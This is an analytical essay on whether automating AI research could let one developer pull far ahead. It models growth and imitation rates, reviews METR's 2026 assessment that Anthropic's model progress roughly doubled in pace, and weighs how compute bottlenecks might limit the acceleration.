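If r is 2, the exponent is one half, so software that is four times as good improves twice as fast. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative, and software improves more slowly as it gets better.

Suppose two developers follow this curve three months apart, r is 2, and the first doubling takes three months. The leader's first five doublings take 3, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.75 months. When the leader finishes its first doubling, the follower is only starting, so the leader's software is twice as good. The leader finishes its fifth after about 8.4 months, when the follower has had 5.4 months and made about 2.2 doublings. The gap is then 2.8 doublings, which makes the leader's software about seven times as good as the follower's.

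The calendar lag is still exactly three months.

The same calculation with other values of r shows how much depends on it:

| r | Time for the leader's five doublings | Gap at that point | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 months | 0.3 doublings | 3 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 1 doubling | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 1.5 doublings | 3 months |
| 2 | 8.4 months | 2.8 doublings | 3 months |

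This curve probably exaggerates the acceleration, because it assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only about 23%. With that figure and r still at 2, the leader would be about 1.5 doublings ahead after its fifth doubling, instead of 2.8.

The initial speed-up could therefore widen a lead more than the acceleration does. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months, so their median speed-up of eight would cut the doubling time to about eleven days. In the three months before the follower automated, the leader would make eight doublings instead of one. Acceleration at an r of 1.2 would add only about one more. They also assume that software supplies half of all progress, so eight doublings equal a year of overall progress at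 the old pace. A three-month lead would grow to a year, even if r were exactly 1.

### A follower that learns from the leader

The analysis so far assumes that the follower makes every discovery itself. Real followers also read papers, hire rivals' staff and study rivals' models, so they can move faster than their own research would allow. A simple equation can include this effect. The equation doesn't come from any of the works above, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

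Measure the gap in years of progress at the old pace. Then

change in the gap per year = leader's pace − follower's own pace − (imitation rate × gap)

A follower has more to copy when it is further behind, so imitation narrows a large gap by more each year than a small one. Suppose imitation alone would halve any gap in six months, a rate of about 1.39 a year, and the follower's own research continues at the old pace of 1. If the leader's pace rises to 3, the gap grows until imitation offsets the leader's extra speed, at (3 − 1) ÷ 1.39, or about 1.4 years. If the leader's pace rises to 10, the gap settles at about 6.5 years.

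Dividing the gap by the leader's pace gives the calendar lag:

| Leader's pace | Follower's own pace | Gap, in years at the old pace | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 1 | 0.25 | about 2 months |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | about 6 months |
| 10 | 1 | 6.5 | about 8 months |
| 10 | 5 | 3.6 | about 4 months |

The first row roughly matches the race between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. A leader working at ten times the old pace would have a gap 26 times as large as in that row, but a lag only about four times as long. With this imitation rate, the lag would stay under nine months however fast the leader went. Judging by release dates, a lead equal to six and a half years of progress at the old pace would look only slightly longer than the lead American developers had over Chinese ones in 2026.

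The gap would take time to open. If a leader three months ahead suddenly reached a pace of 10, it would be about 3.4 years ahead after six months and 4.9 years ahead after a year. For the first few months, its lead in calendar time would change little, even though the gap was growing quickly.

The equation may overstate the follower's ability to keep up. In the third row, the follower moves as fast as the leader and gets nine tenths of its progress from imitation, so it would have to absorb nine years of progress at the old pace every year. If it could absorb only four, the gap would never level off, and the calendar lag would grow by about six months a year. The rate of imitation could also change if the leader published less or kept its best models to itself.

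### What the widening depends on

The company that automates first gets the advantage, and it need not be the one with the best model. Suppose that in the earlier example with r at 2, the follower automates while the leader keeps using human researchers and doubles its software every three months. The follower starts one doubling behind and passes the leader after about seven months. So automation could turn a small lead into a large one, or it could let a rival overtake the leader.

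It also matters whether the follower automates at all. With an eightfold speed-up, a follower that automates three months later stays eight doublings behind if progress doesn't accelerate further. One that never automates falls seven more doublings behind every three months, and its lag in calendar time grows too. Imitation would limit how far it falls behind, but it would depend on imitation more and more. A follower with fewer chips might automate and still progress more slowly than the leader.

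Finally, r has to stay above 1 for the acceleration to continue. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its limit and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. Progress then starts to slow, and the gap between two developers on the same curve starts to shrink. If both reach the limit, the follower gets there three months after the leader and the gap closes. A large lead would then be temporary, though the leader might be able to do a great deal with it while it lasted.

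The acceleration could also stop much earlier if AI speeds up only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two costly processes and AI can improve only one of them. As that process gets cheaper, the other makes up more of the total cost, so further gains on the first reduce the total very little. Some parts of the work also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

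Progress could also be uneven across skills. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A leader could then be years ahead at writing software and finding security flaws, but only months ahead at running a business or planning a military campaign. The size of its lead would depend on which skills its rivals had to match.

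## Has automated research already sped up the leading developers?

Nobody can check the simulations above against a real case yet, but developers already use AI for much of their research. If the feedback loop has begun, their models should be improving faster than before. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in the autumn of 2026.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 5 November 2026).

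### What METR could see

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything would prevent a further speed-up. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of training efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

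Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who met its staff often, collected data for them and ran analyses. METR thought these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration, but much of what it learned came through the company it was assessing.

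### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal and public tests, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's published ECI scores.

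To detect a change of pace, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. Using October 2025 as the date, METR estimated that scores had since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic had made about two years of progress at its old pace in one year.

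A rough conversion into points helps to show the size of the change. Anthropic had earlier fitted a line to its own leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. A pace 1.9 times as fast would be about 26 points a year. (The true figure is a little different, because Claude Opus 4.6 came out after October 2025.)

The result depends on which models the analysis includes and how it treats the benchmarks:

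| Estimate of the acceleration | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 and the figure of 1.4 come from Lorica's summary. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the main estimate look firmer than it is, because it covers only the statistical uncertainty within one method of analysis. With other reasonable methods, the estimated acceleration could nearly disappear. METR's own judgement, which also draws on evidence outside the index, is the fairest single summary.

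According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with the model) because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October, respectively.

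The internal models also help distinguish a one-off jump from a faster trend. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, or roughly five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above it. From released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. A single leap also makes the later trend line steeper for a while, but this effect fades as more ordinary models arrive. thezvi, who had been sceptical of the one-leap account, thinks the internal models rule it out. They count against it, but three models in about four months is a short record.

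METR also gave reasons why the index could mislead in either direction. AECI could overstate the speedup because it concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, where progress may be faster than on messier work. Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The index could understate the speedup because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and because it had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

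### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR reasoned that, because improvements get harder to find, the pace should suddenly double only if some input grows much faster than before. METR was confident that training compute, the obvious candidate, had not been growing faster than usual. Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its research was the most likely explanation for most of the remaining speedup.

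METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution, instead of 1.9 times. AI would then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.6. METR thought other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew afterwards.

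Anthropic staff told METR that AI had sped up their research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. So far, the speed-up has come mostly from limited automation, with people still directing the work.

The staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the average for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

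Outsiders had doubted such reports for months. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier claim of fourfold productivity. Taken literally, the claim would mean that AI was as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. The post judged this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It found problems with the survey's sample size, framing and answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

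To avoid relying on self-reports, METR researcher Kwa (2026) measured the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Because writing code is only part of a researcher's job, Kwa then estimated the effect on total output. Under every standard economic model he tried, the gain from coding agents alone was more than twofold.

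A simplified example, which is not Kwa's own calculation, shows the reasoning. Suppose that coding counts for a third of research output, so that output rises with the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then gives twice as much research. If coding counts for half, the gain is 2.8-fold. These gains hold only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and AI can easily write long code that a person would have kept short. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion, and he disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had.

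A productivity gain of 12 and a pace of 1.9 can both be roughly right. Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that doubling the research workforce makes software progress only about 23% faster. If a twelvefold gain in productivity counts as twelve times as many researchers, software progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. If software supplies half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress would be about 1.55 times as fast. That is close to the 1.6 implied by METR's guess about AI's share, but the match may be luck, since every step is rough.

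### The evidence that Anthropic removed

These conclusions are hard for outsiders to check. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, but the public has to trust its judgement much more than METR thought ideal.

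Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them more fully in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse, and would also be commercially sensitive.

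Both reasons are plausible and would have had the same effect, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. The removed evidence might not have settled the question anyway. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports disagreement within METR's team, though most of those on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled.

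METR compared the public risk report that Anthropic issued in August with private data and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This suggests that Anthropic wasn't exaggerating its speed, even though it may have had a motive to, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it free access to their models.

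In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, and thezvi quotes her as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

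Later assessments may be easier to check. In October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access that its own risk staff have. Under the agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can question them in public. McCandlish also promised a report from Anthropic "in the coming weeks" on the pace of progress and where the company stands against its safety policy.

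### How much of the work AI now leads

Anthropic has also measured automation directly, by estimating the share of its research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, so the figures depend partly on Claude's judgement of its own role.

Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.9 times, AI must also speed up much of the work that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

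Benjamin Todd, in a post that thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and estimated that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. That is possible, but AI is likely to take over the easiest tasks first, so the growth in AI's share of the work from 1% to 26% in six months does not show how hard the last quarter will be to automate.

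OpenAI has made similar claims about itself but has not published a comparable measure of pace. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. In the framework's 2025 version, High meant that a model helped OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, Critical, included making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. The High rating is evidence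 that OpenAI also gets substantial help from its models, but a company could earn it without doubling its pace.

Such ratings are also getting harder to check from outside. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to see whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was building it. METR had ten business days and five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's later update on public models, reports that research-relevant abilities are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

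### Will the acceleration last?

In September, before METR published, Anthropic had reached a more cautious conclusion, reporting that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. These statements and METR's later figure are all compatible with a pace that was still rising in the autumn, with the newest models pushing the estimate up. They also fit a steady pace of about 1.7 times that different people measured with different models. The intervals are too wide to tell which explanation is right.

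Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast an even smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, which makes their conclusion more credible because they had to change their minds to reach it.

In September, the writer Ramez Naam reached a sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data, which he read as showing flat performance on real research tasks. If models are no better at the work OpenAI's researchers do, a rising benchmark score may exaggerate how much they help. Naam's reading is about how well models perform tasks at one company, while METR's estimate is about how quickly another company's models improve, so neither refutes the other. But his point supports METR's worry that AECI leans towards work that is easy to check.

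A faster pace also does not mean that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that, with r at 1, each extra point on the ECI would have to raise research effort by at least 15%, and that the actual increase was 9% or less. The later polls at Anthropic, in which reported productivity doubled within a few months, allow a rough update. If the doubling took four months, then at 26 points a year it spanned about 9 points, which is an increase of about 8% a point.

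That is no improvement on the earlier 9%, even though it comes from staff reports that METR considered very weak and probably too high. It also treats a point on Anthropic's index as equal to a point on Epoch's. But at the higher r of about 2.1, where the threshold is about 7%, 8% would just be enough. Because a modest change in r or in the 8% reverses the result, we can't determine from the polls whether the feedback is strong enough.

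METR looked for things that would stop the acceleration, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is probably the most worrying finding in the report, and also one of the least certain. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got new information, and said it was not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't see what changed METR's mind.

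*When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that more data of this kind may not settle the dispute. People with opposite expectations can predict the same early figures. Those who expect an explosion and those who expect a growth spurt that ends when the unautomated parts become the limit both expect progress to speed up at first as AI takes over more of the work. Progress at twice the old pace, with people still leading most of the work, would fit both views. The two groups would disagree about what happens when AI leads 80% or 90% of the work, and no developer has reached that point.

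### One developer or several?

METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past, so it can't show whether Anthropic has moved further ahead of its rivals. A company's pace can double because it has found something that others lack, because every company is speeding up, or because it had been moving slowly.

The figure of 1.4 is more relevant here because it comes from the analysis that includes other developers' models. The Anthropic-only figure may be higher because Anthropic has sped up more than the rest of the industry. It may also be higher because Anthropic's earlier pace was a low starting point, so the figure counts some catching up as acceleration. The record of released models supports at least part of the second explanation, because OpenAI led Epoch's index in October 2025 and Anthropic was behind. A trend line through the whole industry's models would start higher than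 one through Anthropic's alone and have less far to rise.

The 1.4 figure may also be too low for the industry. METR examined only Anthropic, so it could include Anthropic's unreleased models but presumably not those of OpenAI or Google. If OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models were also well ahead of their public ones, the industry's true figure would be higher and Anthropic's acceleration would look less unusual.

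If only Anthropic had sped up, starting the year from October 2025 three months behind OpenAI and moving at 1.9 times the old pace, it would have made almost 11 months more progress than OpenAI by the end of that year, measured at the old pace. That would put it about eight months ahead by the same measure, and it would have reached OpenAI's level about four calendar months earlier. But in early September, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model directly behind Anthropic's best public one. That fits better with both companies speeding up, though the ranking would not show a lead in unreleased models.

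The whole industry has sped up before. Epoch AI found that the best score by any developer began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived and long before AI led much research anywhere.

An industry can appear to accelerate even when no company in it does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he counts (he leaves out Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it. The capability frontier could appear to accelerate in the same way. If the fastest-improving developer takes the lead, the frontier starts to rise at that developer's pace, even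 if no company has sped up.

On balance, the evidence suggests that several developers have sped up, Anthropic perhaps more than the others. By the earlier formula, if two companies stay two months apart and both go 1.9 times as fast, the gap between them grows from two months of progress at the old pace to almost four.

Determining whether the leading developers are speeding up together or one is pulling ahead would require the same kind of assessment at OpenAI and Google, using a common index and including their unreleased models. Anthropic's redactions are a small piece of evidence that it has an advantage. If Anthropic is right that the missing pages would help other developers go faster, then some of its speed comes from things they have not yet worked out.

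## Would scarce computing power hold the leader back?

Researchers can't tell whether most ideas will work until they test them, and tests need chips. A developer that replaced its researchers with a million AI systems would have far more ideas but no more chips to test them on. METR found nothing that would stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further within a year, but a shortage of chips could still hold back a developer that had automated everything else.

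In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Roughly half of its computing power that year went to research and training. Divided among a thousand human researchers, that half would come to about 870 chips each. A million AI researchers would get less than one chip each, and would need some of that computing power just to run.

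### A formula for the queue

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = (aK^p + (1 − a)L^p)^(1/p)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute (the computing power used to test ideas) and L is research labour, from people or AI. K and L both equal 1 today, so Y is also 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at the start. If a is 0.5, an extra 1% of compute helps as much as an extra 1% of labour.

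p measures how easily one input can replace the other. If p is above zero, enough clever researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If p is below zero, L^p shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. With K fixed at 1, Y can then never exceed a^(1/p). When a is 0.5 and p is −0.2, that limit is 32, so even an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make software progress at most 32 times as fast.

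Studies often report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − p), so σ is below 1 exactly when p is negative.

| p | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour (a = 0.5) | Limit with unlimited labour (a = 0.5) | Limit if a is two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none | none |

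The last column may be more realistic. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of a frontier developer's research spending. In a competitive market, a equals that share. Raising a from one half to two thirds lowers the limit at p = −0.2 from 32 to under 8.

A limit on Y would also end the acceleration, because new ideas get harder to find. Once research effort can't rise further, each improvement takes longer than the last.

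### Erdil and Barnett against Davidson

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for a low limit in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Among the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They took this as a sign that experiments matter, but the comparison can't show how far clever thinking could replace them. To estimate that, they borrowed a figure from American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. That makes p about −0.4 and the limit five or six, and they concluded that a software explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold.

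They also pointed out that programmers had been automating parts of research for decades, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, and that scientific progress had not sped up dramatically. They called their evidence low in quality, and thought an explosion unlikely but did not rule it out.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He accepted the formula as a starting point but objected to using estimates of p from other industries. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, but a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would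 be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

Small experiments can help show AI researchers whether an idea will work at full scale, whereas a factory can't test a full-sized washing machine by making a smaller one. Davidson expects automated researchers to use this advantage much better than human researchers do. They could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully, stop failures early and make the code more efficient. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of ability on the same chips, so both inputs to research, labor and experiments, grow.

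A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the biggest models count, and that better software doesn't provide more of those, because developers use the savings to make the biggest models bigger. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, and algorithms kept improving anyway.

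His other argument is an intuition that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up software at least tenfold. He finds a smaller gain implausible, and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible. So he puts p between −0.2 and 0, where chips would hardly matter early on but could matter a great deal once labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. This may understate their early effect, since with a thousand times the labour, the formula gives a pace of 10 at one end of his range and 32 at the other.

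Davidson ends up close to the sceptics. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra chips. Ho, who expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, gave a similar amount of software progress about a 15% chance.

### An attempt to measure it

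Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to estimate σ from data on AI companies. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation they estimated staff numbers, pay, research compute and the price of renting chips.

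Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company responds by buying so much more compute that wages become a smaller part of its budget, it is replacing people with compute. If it can't do that, wages become a larger part. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ by comparing compute per employee with the ratio of wages to chip prices.

They did this in two ways and got opposite answers:

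| What researchers need from chips | Estimate of σ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | Labour can replace compute, so there is no limit |
| Experiments close to frontier size | −0.10, statistically the same as 0 | Extra labour adds nothing without more experiments |

The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of computing power got cheaper, and companies bought so much of it that wages became a smaller share of their budgets. But a near-frontier experiment got more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Its price rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that staff couldn't replace them.

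Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption matters most for the frontier-experiment estimate, because it implies that every company could always run the same number of frontier-sized experiments. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot. Epoch has since estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, which contradicts the one figure they had. The error wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

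The raw-compute estimate has better data behind it but is also unstable. It falls to 1.49 with only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating chip prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and so implies a limit. With a at 0.5, that limit is about 300, so the difference is small in practice.

### Where software progress has come from

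Davidson's historical argument assumes that past software progress came from research. Ho questioned this in the Epoch AI essay that put software progress at about tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs don't look nearly different enough to explain such a large gain.

One explanation is better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. They also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability and took 3% as much computing power to train.

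The other explanation is that a few ideas help much more in large models, as the transformer did in the experiments that Ho cites. Extrapolating those results to a training run about 100,000 times as large as any in the experiments gives the modern transformer an advantage of more than 20,000-fold over the older design. Most of that advantage comes from the transformer itself and a later change in the balance between model size and training data, while the many other inventions added little. The 20,000 figure is a rough guide at best because it depends on such a long extrapolation.

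If ideas that need scale explain much of the progress, Davidson's history is much weaker evidence. Software kept improving as the number of frontier experiments fell, but part of that improvement could have come automatically from larger training runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to look for new ideas that work without scale, and Ho suspects those are hard to find because people would otherwise have found more of them. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

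The data explanation helps Davidson's case because AI workers could write practice tasks and filter text without many huge experiments. Ho thinks better data explains more of the latest gains, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But he considers both explanations important and can't fully account for the numbers with either one.

The dispute affects r, the returns to software research. Ho and Whitfill consider the case where p is 0, so that chips set no absolute limit. If compute makes up two thirds of research input, adding labour alone still has only a third as much effect, and r falls to a third of its value. All their estimates of r then drop below 1. Even the value of about 2.1 implied by Ho's tenfold rate would fall to 0.7.

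But if each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of useful experiments, as Davidson argues, compute is no longer fixed and the cut disappears. Whether r is 0.7 or 2.1 then depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from small experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring what they discover. They acknowledge that testing ideas at full scale would take enough chips for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

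### What the later evidence favours

METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, so Erdil and Barnett's point that automating parts of research had not produced an acceleration is out of date. If AI has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, and software supplies half of that progress, software is improving at about 2.2 times its old pace. That would exceed the limit of 2 for p = −1, which makes the most severe limits look unlikely, but it is well within the limit of five or six from manufacturing. Anthropic was adding chips at its usual rate, so this does not test what happens when chips stay fixed.

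OpenAI's use of coding agents also suggests that extra AI labour is still useful. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Researchers would have less reason to increase their use if they had no spare chips to test the agents' work.

None of this evidence shows how long the speed-up would last after full automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, from September 2026, calls the evidence on compute mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from a month later, leaves the question to future research. Cunningham and colleagues treat experiments, training and running AI researchers as three separate uses of chips, any of which could become the limit. The evidence so far favours Davidson's view that, in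 the early stage, a developer could speed up several times over before chips stopped the acceleration. The sceptics have the better case on whether the acceleration could continue for years of progress, mostly because compute takes up so much of research spending and some ideas need scale.

### A limit on speed makes chips decisive

Near the limit, the formula simplifies to Y = a^(1/p) × K. Labour does not appear in it, so more or better AI researchers no longer help, and a developer with twice as many chips progresses twice as fast.

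Scarce computing power could undo a lead if a rival has more chips. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and chips limit it to four times the old pace of software progress. Its lead then equals one year of progress at the old pace. A rival that is also limited by chips, but has one and a half times as many, moves at six times the old pace. It gains two years of progress on the leader every year and catches up in six months.

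Without a limit, the leader's better software would protect its lead more, because a more efficient model gets more research labour from each chip. Chips would still matter, since automated researchers run on them. Today a developer can partly make up for having fewer chips by hiring better people. After full automation, nearly all its research capacity would depend on chips.

The biggest American developers were fairly evenly matched at the end of 2025, according to Epoch's estimates of computing power in use:

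| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI had less than three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, and about one and a half times as much as Anthropic. If chips determined the speed of progress, and all five developers automated and used their chips in similar ways, none would advance more than three times as fast as another. This makes a runaway lead over every rival harder to open than the simulations with one developer suggest.

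These figures cover all uses, so a developer could gain on the others by moving chips from customers to research. OpenAI could roughly double its research compute this way, but it would lose revenue that pays for the chips. Google has more chips it could move. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google as a whole holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, around a quarter of the world's total and three times what DeepMind was using.

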